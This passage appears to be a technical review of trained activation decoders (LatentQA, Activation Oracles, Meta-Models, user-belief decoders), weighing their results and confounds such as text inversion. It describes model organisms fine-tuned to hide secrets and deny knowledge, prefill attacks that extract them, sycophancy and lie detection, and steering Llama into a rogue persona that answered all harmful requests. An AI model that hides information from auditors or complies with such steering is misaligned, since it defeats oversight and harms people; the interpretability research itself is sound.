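Masking makes it harder to copy words, but it doesn't prevent text inversion. If attention carries the content of the instruction into the activations for the user's message, the decoder can recover that content and write the label from it, without learning whether the target model was going to obey. Writing the label is even easier when the segment includes the reply, because the reply contains the boast.

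### What the label could get wrong

The second label in the table predicts how the model will talk about past difficulties. For the label to be true of the activations, Llama 3 8B would have to be disposed to boast about past difficulties while it reads a message about ambitious goals. No one tested this by asking Llama about past difficulties. The instruction covers only the next reply, so Llama may well not be disposed to keep boasting after that.

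Llama might also ignore the instruction. Pan and colleagues found that the target model didn't always follow its controls, so they had o1 write the replies. In the third row, then, the activations come from Llama processing a boast that o1 wrote, but the label treats the boast as a sign of Llama's own tendencies.

Another problem is that Llama may attend to the instruction only when it starts writing a reply. The activations in the user's message would then contain little information about hubris, and training would reward the decoder for guessing.

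The conference abstract of *LatentQA* calls these answers pseudo-labels, meaning labels that a model generates and that training then treats as correct. The abstract presents them as an advantage because it is easy to generate more. The full paper adds the caveat that the decoder may hallucinate, since there is "no ground truth for latents".

Pan and colleagues used the same dataset to train decoders for Gemma 3 4B and several sizes of Llama 3. These models surely differ in how well they follow an instruction to be subtly hubristic, but their decoders were trained on identical labels. The labels would have varied by model if the researchers had run each target model under the control and recorded what it did.

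Still, labels for simple personas are probably right most of the time, because the instruction is in the target model's context and a decent chat model told to talk like a pirate usually does. Labels that describe subtle traits or predict behaviour several steps away from the instruction are more doubtful.

### The loss and the layers

Training uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the answer. If $A$ stands for the activations, $q$ for the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, the decoder's trainable weights $\phi$ change to lower

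$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log p_\phi(a_t \mid A, q, a_{<t})$$

The target model stays fixed, and the trainable weights are a LoRA on a copy of it. $A$ typically contains about 50 vectors, one for each token in the segment, so this decoder receives far more activation data than a Patchscopes prompt with one vector provides.

To choose the layers, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each of 25 combinations and measured its loss on 500 new controls:

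| Layer where the decoder receives them | Read from layer 0 | From 7 | From 15 | From 22 | From 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.165 | 1.114 | **1.013** | 1.039 | 1.067 |
| 7 | 1.277 | 1.024 | 1.017 | 1.049 | 1.084 |
| 15 | 1.374 | 1.119 | 1.076 | 1.102 | 1.129 |
| 22 | 1.435 | 1.222 | 1.171 | 1.168 | 1.176 |
| 30 | 1.564 | 1.311 | 1.269 | 1.268 | 1.261 |

LatentQA's final setup reads activations from layer 15 and injects them into the decoder at layer 0. The paper's explanation is that middle layers have the richest meaning, and that early injection leaves the decoder the most layers to process it. Late injection is clearly worse, as it was for SelfIE.

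A decoder that reads vectors from layer 0 gets a loss of 1.165 (the top left figure), which is not hugely worse than the best result, even though those vectors contain little beyond the individual words. A good part of each label must be predictable from the words in the segment or from o1's stock phrasing. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that the decoder has learned much about the target's state.

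The loss also fell when Pan and colleagues used more of the training data, and when they increased model size from 1B to 70B parameters. They scaled the target and the decoder together, so the improvement from larger models could come from clearer activations, a more capable decoder, or both.

### Recovering hidden system prompts

In the main reading test, the system prompt tells the target model to adopt a persona, such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model responds to ordinary instructions unrelated to Shannon, and the decoder receives only the activations from the user's message. The decoder answers a question such as what the assistant's most famous discovery is, and GPT-4 uses the answer to pick a name from a list of 25. An easy list mixes fictional characters, scientists and political figures, and a hard list has only scientists. None of the personas were in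 the decoder's training data.

One baseline was SelfIE, which used the same procedure without training. The other was GPT-4, which read the dialogue itself, including the assistant's replies, and guessed the persona. If a method failed on one dialogue, it was given more, up to five.

With Llama 3 8B as the target, the trained decoder led SelfIE by about 76 percentage points on both lists. It led GPT-4 by 2.7 points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. Size made a big difference:

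| Target and decoder | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 30% | 12% |
| Llama 3 3B | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 80% |

On Gemma, GPT-4 got 76% on both lists, and SelfIE got 24% and 16%.

The gap between LIT and SelfIE is convincing evidence that training helps. The comparison with GPT-4 is harder to interpret. In one dialogue, the assistant playing Shannon hints that it is a codebreaker, and GPT-4 can't determine whether it is Shannon or Alan Turing. Pan and colleagues correctly take this as a case where activations yield information that the visible dialogue doesn't. But the target model's system prompt named Claude Shannon, and GPT-4 didn't have that prompt. The decoder only had to recover a name that attention had carried forward. Untrained methods mostly can't do this. However, it is a form of text inversion, and someone with access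 to a model's activations will usually have its system prompt too.

### Answering questions about people and places

The second reading test reuses the factual questions from Patchscopes. The target model processes a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and the decoder has to name the country's currency from the activations. Pan and colleagues report accuracy averaged over the first 15 layers:

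| Question | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company behind a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

On average, LIT beats the probe by 32.2 points and Patchscopes by 38.2, even though its training data included no questions of this kind.

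The comparison with the probe is weak because Pan and colleagues took the probe's scores directly from the Patchscopes paper, where the target model was GPT-J, an older and smaller model than Llama 3 8B. The Patchscopes scores do come from Llama 3, but they are lower than the original ones on GPT-J (24.3% against 51.0% for currencies), so they may not show the method's best performance.

Text inversion is as much of a confound here as it was for Patchscopes, since the decoder may recover only "Italy" and supply "euro" itself. Pan and colleagues praise how well the decoder generalises, saying it is "leveraging its language prior to answer novel questions", but this also describes the confound.

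### Steering a model through the decoder

Because the decoder is a neural network, a researcher can ask how the activations would have to change for it to give a different answer. For a desired answer $a$ to a question $q$, this is the gradient

$$g = \nabla_A \log p_\phi(a \mid A, q)$$

Moving $A$ in the direction of $g$ makes the answer more likely. This edit requires only a sentence, whereas SelfIE's edits required either a vector with the desired description or a judge to reward good descriptions.

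To make a model talk like a pirate, for example, Pan and colleagues first give the target model that instruction and use the decoder's answers to 15 fixed questions about the assistant's persona and tone as the goal. The target model then processes ordinary requests without the pirate instruction. The researchers compute how likely the decoder is to give the pirate answers, and backpropagate through the frozen decoder and the activations into a LoRA on the target's layers up to 15. Because this changes the target's weights, the effect persists after the decoder is removed. They got better results by repeating the update at every layer up to 15, even though the decoder had only learned to read layer 15.

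The quantitative test was to reduce stereotyping, measured on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a stereotype and the other has a small edit that removes it. An unbiased model would assign both the same likelihood, so the gap in log-likelihood should be small and the stereotyped version should be the more likely one in 50% of pairs. RepE (representation engineering) is a rival method that steers along a direction found by contrasting opposite prompts. DPO trains the model to make one response more likely than another.

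| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Gap in log-likelihood | Stereotyped version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.05 | 64.3% |
| Prompting | 3.95 | 67.9% |
| RepE | 4.38 | 61.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.61 | 64.5% |
| DPO | 3.82 | 61.7% |
| LIT | 3.70 | 60.9% |

Only LIT improved significantly on both measures compared with no steering. But the effect is small, and the margins of error (0.09 for the gap, about 1.2 points for the percentage) are too wide to show that LIT beats DPO. Unlike DPO, LIT didn't need labelled examples of stereotypes. In a separate test of steering the sentiment of continuations, LIT was best at making them negative, but RepE was clearly better at making them positive.

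The other steering results are mostly qualitative. When Pan and colleagues steered Llama to love the Golden Gate Bridge and asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended the bridge's toll plaza. RepE produced bridge puns that broke down into gibberish. According to the project page for *LatentQA*, RepE was designed for concepts with two opposite poles, so it was at a disadvantage here. LIT is imprecise too. A model steered to promote veganism answered a question about the colour of the sky by scolding the user for not listening.

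The researchers also steered Llama towards being a rogue biologist, chemist or hacker. Before steering, it gave harmful information on none of 30 harmful requests or 30 harmless ones. Afterwards, by their own manual count, it did so on 100% of the harmful requests and 87% of the harmless ones. The only baseline was the unsteered model, so there's no way to tell how much of the increase is due to the decoder and how much any fine-tuning towards a malicious persona would have achieved.

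Pan and colleagues reasonably cite the steering results as a reason to trust the decoder's readings. When the gradient changed the activations so that the decoder would answer "like a pirate", the target model's behaviour changed to match, so what the decoder reads as a persona is connected to what produces the persona. The gradient could instead have found meaningless changes that only fooled the decoder. The change in behaviour is causal evidence, which the reading tests lack, but it covers only a handful of broad traits, and the researchers had pushed the activations towards a known answer. A decoder could pass this test and still be wrong about an ordinary activation, for example by reporting an instruction that the target model has read but won't follow. Pan and colleagues also argue that a decoder that hallucinated could not score so well on the reading tasks. High average accuracy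 does rule out constant hallucination, but it doesn't help a user identify which answers are false.

### Meta-Models, a parallel design

Pan and colleagues describe LIT as the first attempt to train a LatentQA system. Two months before its release, however, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) had trained a similar decoder in *Meta-Models*. Theirs only answers yes or no, but they tested it more ambitiously, by checking whether it could detect lies without having been trained on any.

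Costarelli and colleagues used phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to decode activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different model family. They put a few examples in Llama's prompt to make it behave in a certain way, such as repeatedly giving negative opinions of films. They then inserted Llama's activations just after phi-2's embedding layer and asked phi-2 about the behaviour. Training covered sentiment, emotions and languages. In the lying test, the prompt included the correct answer to a question, and Llama gave a false one.

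Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. A decoder trained only on the sentiment of film reviews scored about 75%, but adding emotions and languages to the training data lowered the score to about 50%. The untrained decoder scored only about 20%, presumably because it often failed to answer yes or no at all. Each decoder's score is the average of just two runs. Costarelli and colleagues conclude that the method generalises better than probes, but they report no probe results for the lying test. The 75% score is intriguing, but it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it, because the results vary so much with the training mix.

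It is also a little surprising that phi-2 could read Llama's activations at all, since a Ministral decoder completely failed to name currencies from them. Answering a yes-or-no question about a model's general behaviour probably requires much less detail than naming a currency.

### Narrow data and a failed reproduction

Pan and colleagues list their data's lack of diversity as a limitation, since it covers only three kinds of control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also questions how well the learned mapping generalises. Karvonen and colleagues later included the dataset, which they call system-prompt question answering, in a more varied training mix. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) uses a LatentQA decoder as a baseline.

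*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) was meant to include LatentQA as a baseline for identifying a document's topic, but its researchers couldn't reproduce the original system from the released code and checkpoint. They left it out of their results because a broken baseline would have made their own method look better. The failure may only reflect a problem with the released files, and it doesn't contradict LatentQA's published numbers.

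## Activation Oracles, question-answering decoders trained on varied tasks

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released Activation Oracles, decoders that use LatentQA's basic method but are trained on a much wider mix of tasks. They wanted a single decoder that could answer almost any question about an activation, even one from a model fine-tuned to hide something, without having been trained on activations from such models.

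### Adding an activation to a placeholder

For three activations from layer 18, an oracle's prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The researcher's code rescales each activation $v$ and adds it to the oracle's own vector $h$ at one of the question marks:

$$h' = h + \|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. The length of $h$ is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the length of $v$ is 2. Dividing $v$ by its length gives $(0, 1)$, and multiplying by 5 gives $(0, 5)$, so

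$$h' = (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9)$$

An activation of $(0, 200)$ would give the same result. This norm-matched injection removes the need to choose a scale, which caused trouble for untrained decoders. But the oracle receives only the activation's direction, so any information in its length is lost.

LatentQA replaces the decoder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement, the oracle's own vectors at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 with injection after the first layer and 100,000 after the second. Addition with matched lengths fixed this. They chose to inject after the second layer because injecting after the first lowered Llama 3.3 70B's scores on later tests by between 1% and 11%, though the two smaller open models showed no difference in training loss.

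### Three kinds of training data

The training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | LatentQA's labels |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Can you predict the next 10 tokens? | The text itself |

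The classification data covers truth, sentiment, grammatical tense and a few other properties. For example, for the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy", the correct answer to "Is this statement true?" is no. The answers, like LatentQA's labels, come from the text and not from the activation.

In two-thirds of the classification examples, the oracle gets a single activation from one to five tokens before the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues favoured single activations because an oracle with activations for the whole text could often recover the text and classify that. They also varied the position, since an oracle trained on only one position generalised poorly.

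For context prediction, Karvonen and colleagues take one or more neighbouring activations from a web page or a chat and train the oracle to write the tokens just before or just after them. They compare this task to language model pre-training because it needs no labels and can use any amount of text. On web pages, though, the answers are other people's words, so they don't depend on what the target model would have written.

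Training took only 10 hours on a single H100 (a data-centre graphics chip) for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. The activations come from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the target model. Since the oracle is a copy of the target with a LoRA on top, the code can use the same weights for both, switching the LoRA off to compute the activations and on to decode them.

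Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle only on the original model and then apply it to fine-tuned versions. This method assumes that the original model doesn't already have the trait an auditor is looking for. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe*, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found that an oracle trained on a model with a quirk rarely detects that quirk.

### Models trained to keep secrets

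To test whether an oracle can reveal information that a model withholds, researchers need models whose hidden information they already know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of such models, called model organisms, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

The secret-word models, based on Gemma 2 9B, play the game Taboo. Each gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations either, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced this type of model a few months earlier.

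The user-gender models, also based on Gemma, give advice that fits a woman (or, in another version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender. The hidden-constraint model, a Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request along with an instruction, such as to reply in Polish, written in Base64 (a standard way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols). The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode it for the user.

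Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models used their secrets, for example by giving the user-gender models multiple-choice questions where the right answer depended on gender. They then had a smaller language model guess each secret using various tools. Some tools, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, read the target's internals, while others only used prompts. In a prefill attack, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish it. A related method has the model write the user's next message, because the training to hide the secret mostly applies to the assistant's messages.

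Karvonen and colleagues asked the target model for its secret, which its replies did not reveal, and gave their oracles the activations from these prompts. For the user-gender models, the prompt was "What gender do you have on file for me?" The oracle then had to answer a single question about the activations.

| Secret | Oracle | Best earlier tool that reads internals |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% |
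| Hidden constraint | 59% | 52% |

The oracle identified the user's gender correctly about 97% of the time, which also beat the earlier internal tools. But prompting with one form or another of prefill attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both gender and hidden constraints. That was close to the oracle's result on gender and much better than its result on hidden constraints. The oracle had a big lead over the earlier internal tools only on the secret word, and it still got four out of five words wrong.

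Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the secret word is so hard to read because a model can refuse a direct demand for it without using the word in its computation, so the activations may often not contain it. The position of the activations also matters a lot. An oracle trained on only the LatentQA data found the word 4.4% of the time from the activations of the whole prompt and 21.6% of the time from just the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which is as large an improvement as the oracle got from all the extra training data. An auditor who doesn't know the secret has no good way to find the best position.

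The oracle may have done poorly on hidden constraints because of the target model. Replying to a commenter, Karvonen and colleagues said their best guess was that the model had only half learned the task. It scored about 50% on following new encoded instructions, up from about 15% before fine-tuning. If so, the decoded instruction may be only partly present in the activations, while a direct attack can make the model decode it in full.

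The 7-point lead over earlier tools is also less impressive than it looks. Cywiński and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B to guess the constraints because that model can't decode Base64. The oracle is a 70B Llama, whose base version has some ability to do so. The encoded string is in the prompt, so the oracle could in principle recover it from the activations and decode it with its own weights. Karvonen and colleagues say the prompt alone doesn't reveal any of the secrets, but this isn't quite right for a reader who can decode Base64.

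A more general worry about model organisms is that fine-tuning on a narrow topic can bias a model's activations towards that topic even on unrelated prompts, which makes the secret easy to read. This happened in an earlier draft by Cywiński and colleagues, where tools that read the model's internals were unrealistically successful at finding the secret word. They fixed it by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat, and Karvonen and colleagues used the corrected models.

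### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The fourth test was about identifying what fine-tuning had changed. Karvonen and colleagues made six models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B separately on risky financial advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports, and bad medical advice. Training on such narrow material can lead to emergent misalignment, where a model also behaves badly on unrelated topics.

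They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's and gave the oracle the differences for the first ten tokens, with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" The oracle's training data had included no difference vectors. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received the oracle's answers and could also prompt both models before guessing what the fine-tuning had been about.

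Another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5, and the oracle averaged about 2. A guess gets a 2 if it identifies roughly the right topic, such as finance, without noticing that the advice is bad. Text inversion can't explain how the oracle got the topic right, because a joke about a barista has nothing to do with finance. The tool that combines Patchscopes with steering scored the same, though the oracle needed no tuning. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse.

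Karvonen and colleagues argue that 2 may be close to the highest possible score because most of the models showed little broad misbehaviour for an auditor to report. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, which largely prevented emergent misalignment. Only one of the six models, the Qwen trained on financial advice, gave misaligned answers to general questions at a significant rate (18%).

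This reasonably explains the lack of 5s, but it doesn't fully explain why the scores stop at 2. The models kept their bad habits within their own topic, and the grading scale awards a 4 for guessing the topic and that the fine-tuning was unsafe. An agent that noticed "finance" in the oracle's answers and then asked for investment advice could, in principle, have found out that the advice was reckless.

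### More varied data or just more of it

Karvonen and colleagues measured the benefit of the mix by adding one kind of data at a time. They compared an untrained model, an oracle trained only on system prompts, one also trained on classification, and one trained on everything. The full mix did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. The wider mix also made training more reliable. On user gender, the system-prompt oracle scored 91% at its best learning rate but 65% at its second best.

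Each step added more examples as well as a new task, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. They trained one oracle on 400,000 examples of system prompts and classification, and another on 400,000 examples of which 60% were context prediction. The second did better on most tests, even though it saw far fewer questions and answers. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so variety and quantity both seem to help.

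The experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of context prediction itself. An oracle may learn more per example from that task than from yes-or-no questions. Training an oracle on 400,000 examples of context prediction alone would have helped to distinguish the two effects.

Much of the gain also depends on what the tests measure. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reran several decoders on their own data under a single protocol. LatentQA scored higher than Activation Oracles, with 0.475 against 0.423 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.516 against 0.496 on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The test measures how well a decoder can answer questions about a short passage from the passage's last activation. This rewards recovering text, so the result doesn't contradict the auditing results, but it does show that the oracle recipe isn't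 always better.

### Vague answers, hens and BANANA

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely express uncertainty, because they aren't trained to express it. They also doubt that oracles are the best tool for many practical problems. In one informal test, Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong, but asking Qwen follow-up questions about its answer worked about as well.

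Others soon had similar trouble on a larger scale. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) applied the released oracles to Qwen3 models that nobody had fine-tuned to hide anything, mostly the 32B model as it reasoned through problems in writing. When asked what the model was uncertain about, the oracle would name the model's calculations, which is true of almost any maths problem. A judge model rated 49.4% of answers as vague or generic.

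The more specific answers were often wrong. On a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle reported that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. The BANANA answer has the right kind of mathematics but the wrong object, and a reader could not detect the error from its fluent wording.

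Correct answers are also hard to interpret. Besides the risk of text inversion, the oracle may be answering from its own training rather than from the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and then repeated the questions without injecting any activations. The oracle detected the censorship at least as often without them. It is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it has learned the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have made it more likely to state them.

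They therefore designed tests where recovering nearby text shouldn't help. In one, the target was about to answer an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number. It kept answering "10" and "12", even when the correct result was 138 or −8369.

In another test, the oracle had to tell sycophantic replies from ordinary ones. The sycophantic replies were to moral dilemmas where a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed Qwen's verdict, although its written reasoning didn't mention the user. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 with activations from the whole reply. A probe reached 0.77, but that is probably too high because Jakkli and colleagues tested it on its own training data. The test set also had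 only 10 prompts of each kind.

The most carefully controlled test used puzzles in two versions, one complete and one missing a crucial piece of information. One puzzle about a swimming pool gave either its length and width or only its floor area. The researchers took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. They also inserted the exact words from the complete version into a run on the incomplete one.

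| Puzzle | Words at the chosen point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third rows have identical words but different contexts, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It never named what was missing. This is fairly strong evidence that the oracle relied on the words. The evidence would be stronger if a probe had shown that those few activations contained the difference. *Building Better Activation Oracles* concedes that perhaps no oracle can extract this information.

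Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could explain why a model backtracks, that is, writes something like "Wait" and reconsiders. Across 2,300 cases, about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could get from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would backtrack for a new reason. The oracle gave the new reason in eight of them, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before "Wait".

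The oracles did work in a few settings. When the researchers steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate, its reply looked normal, yet the oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea. Jakkli and colleagues think this sensitivity to steering may explain the oracles' good results on model organisms. If fine-tuning adds a constant push to a model's activations, much like steering does, then an oracle that detects steering well will also detect fine-tuned secrets well. The activations of a model that has not been steered or fine-tuned in this way may be much harder to read.

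A conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that all future evaluations include tasks that control for text inversion and a run without activations. The run without activations takes little extra work, so there is little reason to omit it.

### Rebuilding the recipe

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026), written by a team including Karvonen and Nanda, responds directly to these problems. The researchers changed how they trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B and measured the effect on AObench, a new collection of 11 tests that includes several of Jakkli's. Its overall score is adjusted for chance.

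| Change | Effect on the AObench score |
|---|---|
| New questions and answers in place of LatentQA's | 0.244 to 0.310 |
| Context prediction on text the target model wrote | 0.244 to 0.274 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | Up by 0.025 |
| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | Up by about 0.05 |
| Injection at twice the strength | Marginal gain |
| All changes together | 0.244 to 0.435 |

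The biggest improvement came from replacing the LatentQA data. The researchers thought its questions often had no answer in the activations, so the decoder could only recover text or guess. For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from the target model, splits it in two, and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part.

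This shifts the training partly from imitation towards prediction. Claude still writes the questions, but the answers depend on what the target model went on to write. Unlike LatentQA's labels, they would change if the target model changed.

The second change applies the same idea to context prediction. Predicting the rest of a web page mostly requires information about the preceding text. Text written by the target model should depend more on the target's internal state, and it is also the kind of text on which auditors will mostly use oracles. The argument makes sense, but the gain was small. How much each change contributed is also a little uncertain, because the new questions come from the target's own writing too.

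Doubling the injection strength changes the formula to

$$h' = h + 2\|h\| \, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

so the earlier example would give $(3, 14)$ instead of $(3, 9)$. The overall score barely moved, but the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 79% to 85%. The researchers suspect that language models rarely let one token determine a whole answer, and that a stronger injection helps to overcome this habit.

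Hallucination initially got worse with the new questions, because an oracle that makes specific claims has more chances to be wrong. As the researchers added the other changes, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain but still low. The researchers call the capability improvements marginal and say that the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use. They also warn that the judge models are noisy.

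The oracle also did better when given activations from more tokens. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining backtracking from a single activation, 1.54 from 5 activations, 1.94 from 20 and 2.10 from 50. With 20 activations, it roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did slightly better. More activations also make it possible to recover more of the text, so this trend alone doesn't show that the oracle extracts any information beyond the text itself.

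AObench checks this more directly by giving the oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and testing whether its answers change appropriately. The new oracles improved significantly on this test, which is probably the paper's most encouraging result, since the original oracle had failed a very similar test with the incomplete puzzles.

Other attempts didn't work out. Decoders trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. The researchers also tried rewarding answers that a language model judged to be good. Some of these runs collapsed into repetitive output, and the rest raised some scores and lowered others. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably distinguish good descriptions of activations from bad ones, even with written criteria.

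The paper also disputes one of Jakkli and colleagues' results, arguing that the oracles looked bad at detecting sycophancy because Qwen tends to answer "No" to everything. On a similar test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but an AUC of 0.83 when the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Comparing probabilities is therefore useful when evaluating an oracle, but the bias towards "No" can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues' score of 0.60 was already an AUC. The two tests probably differ in some other way, such as the prompts, model size or scoring method.

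The most practical suggestion for current users is to ask an oracle the same question ten times and trust an answer only if most of the responses agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten agreed, the answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an oracle that outputs "10" for every arithmetic problem would also pass this filter.

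The researchers expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for oracles than context prediction is. Early in the project, they also trained a model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence. If this result held on every task, they write, oracles could still help locate information in a particular activation or audit a different model, but they would have no advantage over reading the text when monitoring what a model is doing.

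## Explainers trained on the measured behaviour of a model

LatentQA's labels rest on the assumption that a model told to boast will boast. Two projects from 2025 instead base their labels on the target model's observed behaviour. Both involve Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for studying AI systems. One trains a decoder to report what a chat model assumes about its user. The other trains decoders, which it calls explainers, mostly to predict the results of experiments on a model.

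### What a model assumes about its user

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a decoder to read a chat model's assumptions about its user from the model's activations. For example, after a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model may assume that the user is French and quote the dollar's exchange rate against the euro. The training labels are the model's revealed beliefs, meaning the assumptions that its replies show, rather than the user's real nationality, which the model may have guessed wrong. If a model answers a question about renewing a driving licence with an address in Tokyo, it presumably believes that the user lives in Japan.

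The SynthSys training set covers 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every dialogue has a system prompt that reveals one value, such as "You're conversing with someone who fits in exercise a few times each month." The user then asks a question whose answer depends on that value, such as how many calories to eat per day.

The target model, Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, replies twice to each dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini reads each reply and answers a multiple-choice question about which value the assistant assumed, with the options in ten different orders. Averaging over replies and orders gives a probability $p(a)$ for each value $a$. Choi and colleagues keep the dialogue only if the intended value $a^*$ comes out on top and

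$$p(a^*) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a^*) + 0.01$$

The baseline is the same measurement without the system prompt. It matters because some models treat users as American by default, so a reply that suits an American doesn't show that the system prompt affected the model.

Only 20% of the dialogues (78,964 of 399,232) passed for the 8B model, and 26% passed for the 70B model. Many of the rejected replies probably revealed nothing either way, but the low pass rate is still a concern for labels written from the system prompt alone. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, between them rechecked the replies and wrote questions and answers for those that passed. The decoder is of the LatentQA type and receives activations only from the user's message. *Predictive Concept Decoders* fine-tunes a different kind of decoder on the same sort of data.

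The filter keeps a dialogue only when the model's belief agrees with the system prompt. This removes false labels, but it also removes the cases that would expose text inversion. Text inversion would give the right answer on every remaining training example, as the human simulator does in the first three rows of the SmartVault table. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) avoids this problem by training on the model's probabilities for all the possible values, whether or not they fit the user.

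### New attributes and real conversations

Choi and colleagues held six attributes out of training, including gender, age group and marital status. On these, the decoder usually did at least as well as asking the target model an open question about the user. It did worse on country, occupation and religion when users described themselves in stereotyped ways, such as by mentioning a favourite dish.

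The most informative test uses PRISM, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, because Llama's belief about the user often differs from the truth there. For gender, the 8B decoder matched the user's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' real gender did. This suggests that the decoder reads Llama's guess, although the decoder is itself a copy of Llama and could also be recovering the user's words and applying the same stereotypes to them.

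The labels made only a modest difference to how well the decoders read activations. Choi and colleagues trained another decoder on LatentQA's original data. It was nearly perfect on the stereotyped self-descriptions, about as good as their other decoder on PRISM and slightly worse on SynthSys. Training on the unfiltered dialogues usually gave similar or worse readings. Where the readings were worse, the beliefs may not be the reason, since the filter also removes badly written examples.

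The difference was bigger in steering. The researchers used LatentQA's gradient method to change the activations until the decoder named a new gender or country. When the decoder read only layer 15, its answer changed but Llama's behaviour mostly didn't. Edits made with a decoder that read every layer also changed Llama's behaviour, but they were less effective when that decoder was trained on LatentQA's data.

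The best evidence that these decoders use more than the input text comes from edits to the model's activations that were selected without using the decoder. Choi and colleagues found groups of neurons that influence Llama's inference of the user's country: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they amplified a group while Llama processed the user's message, Llama's answer shifted towards that group's country. The decoder's answer shifted roughly with it, even when the decoder read only layer 15. Text inversion can't easily explain this, since the user's words stayed the same.

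### Three things to explain

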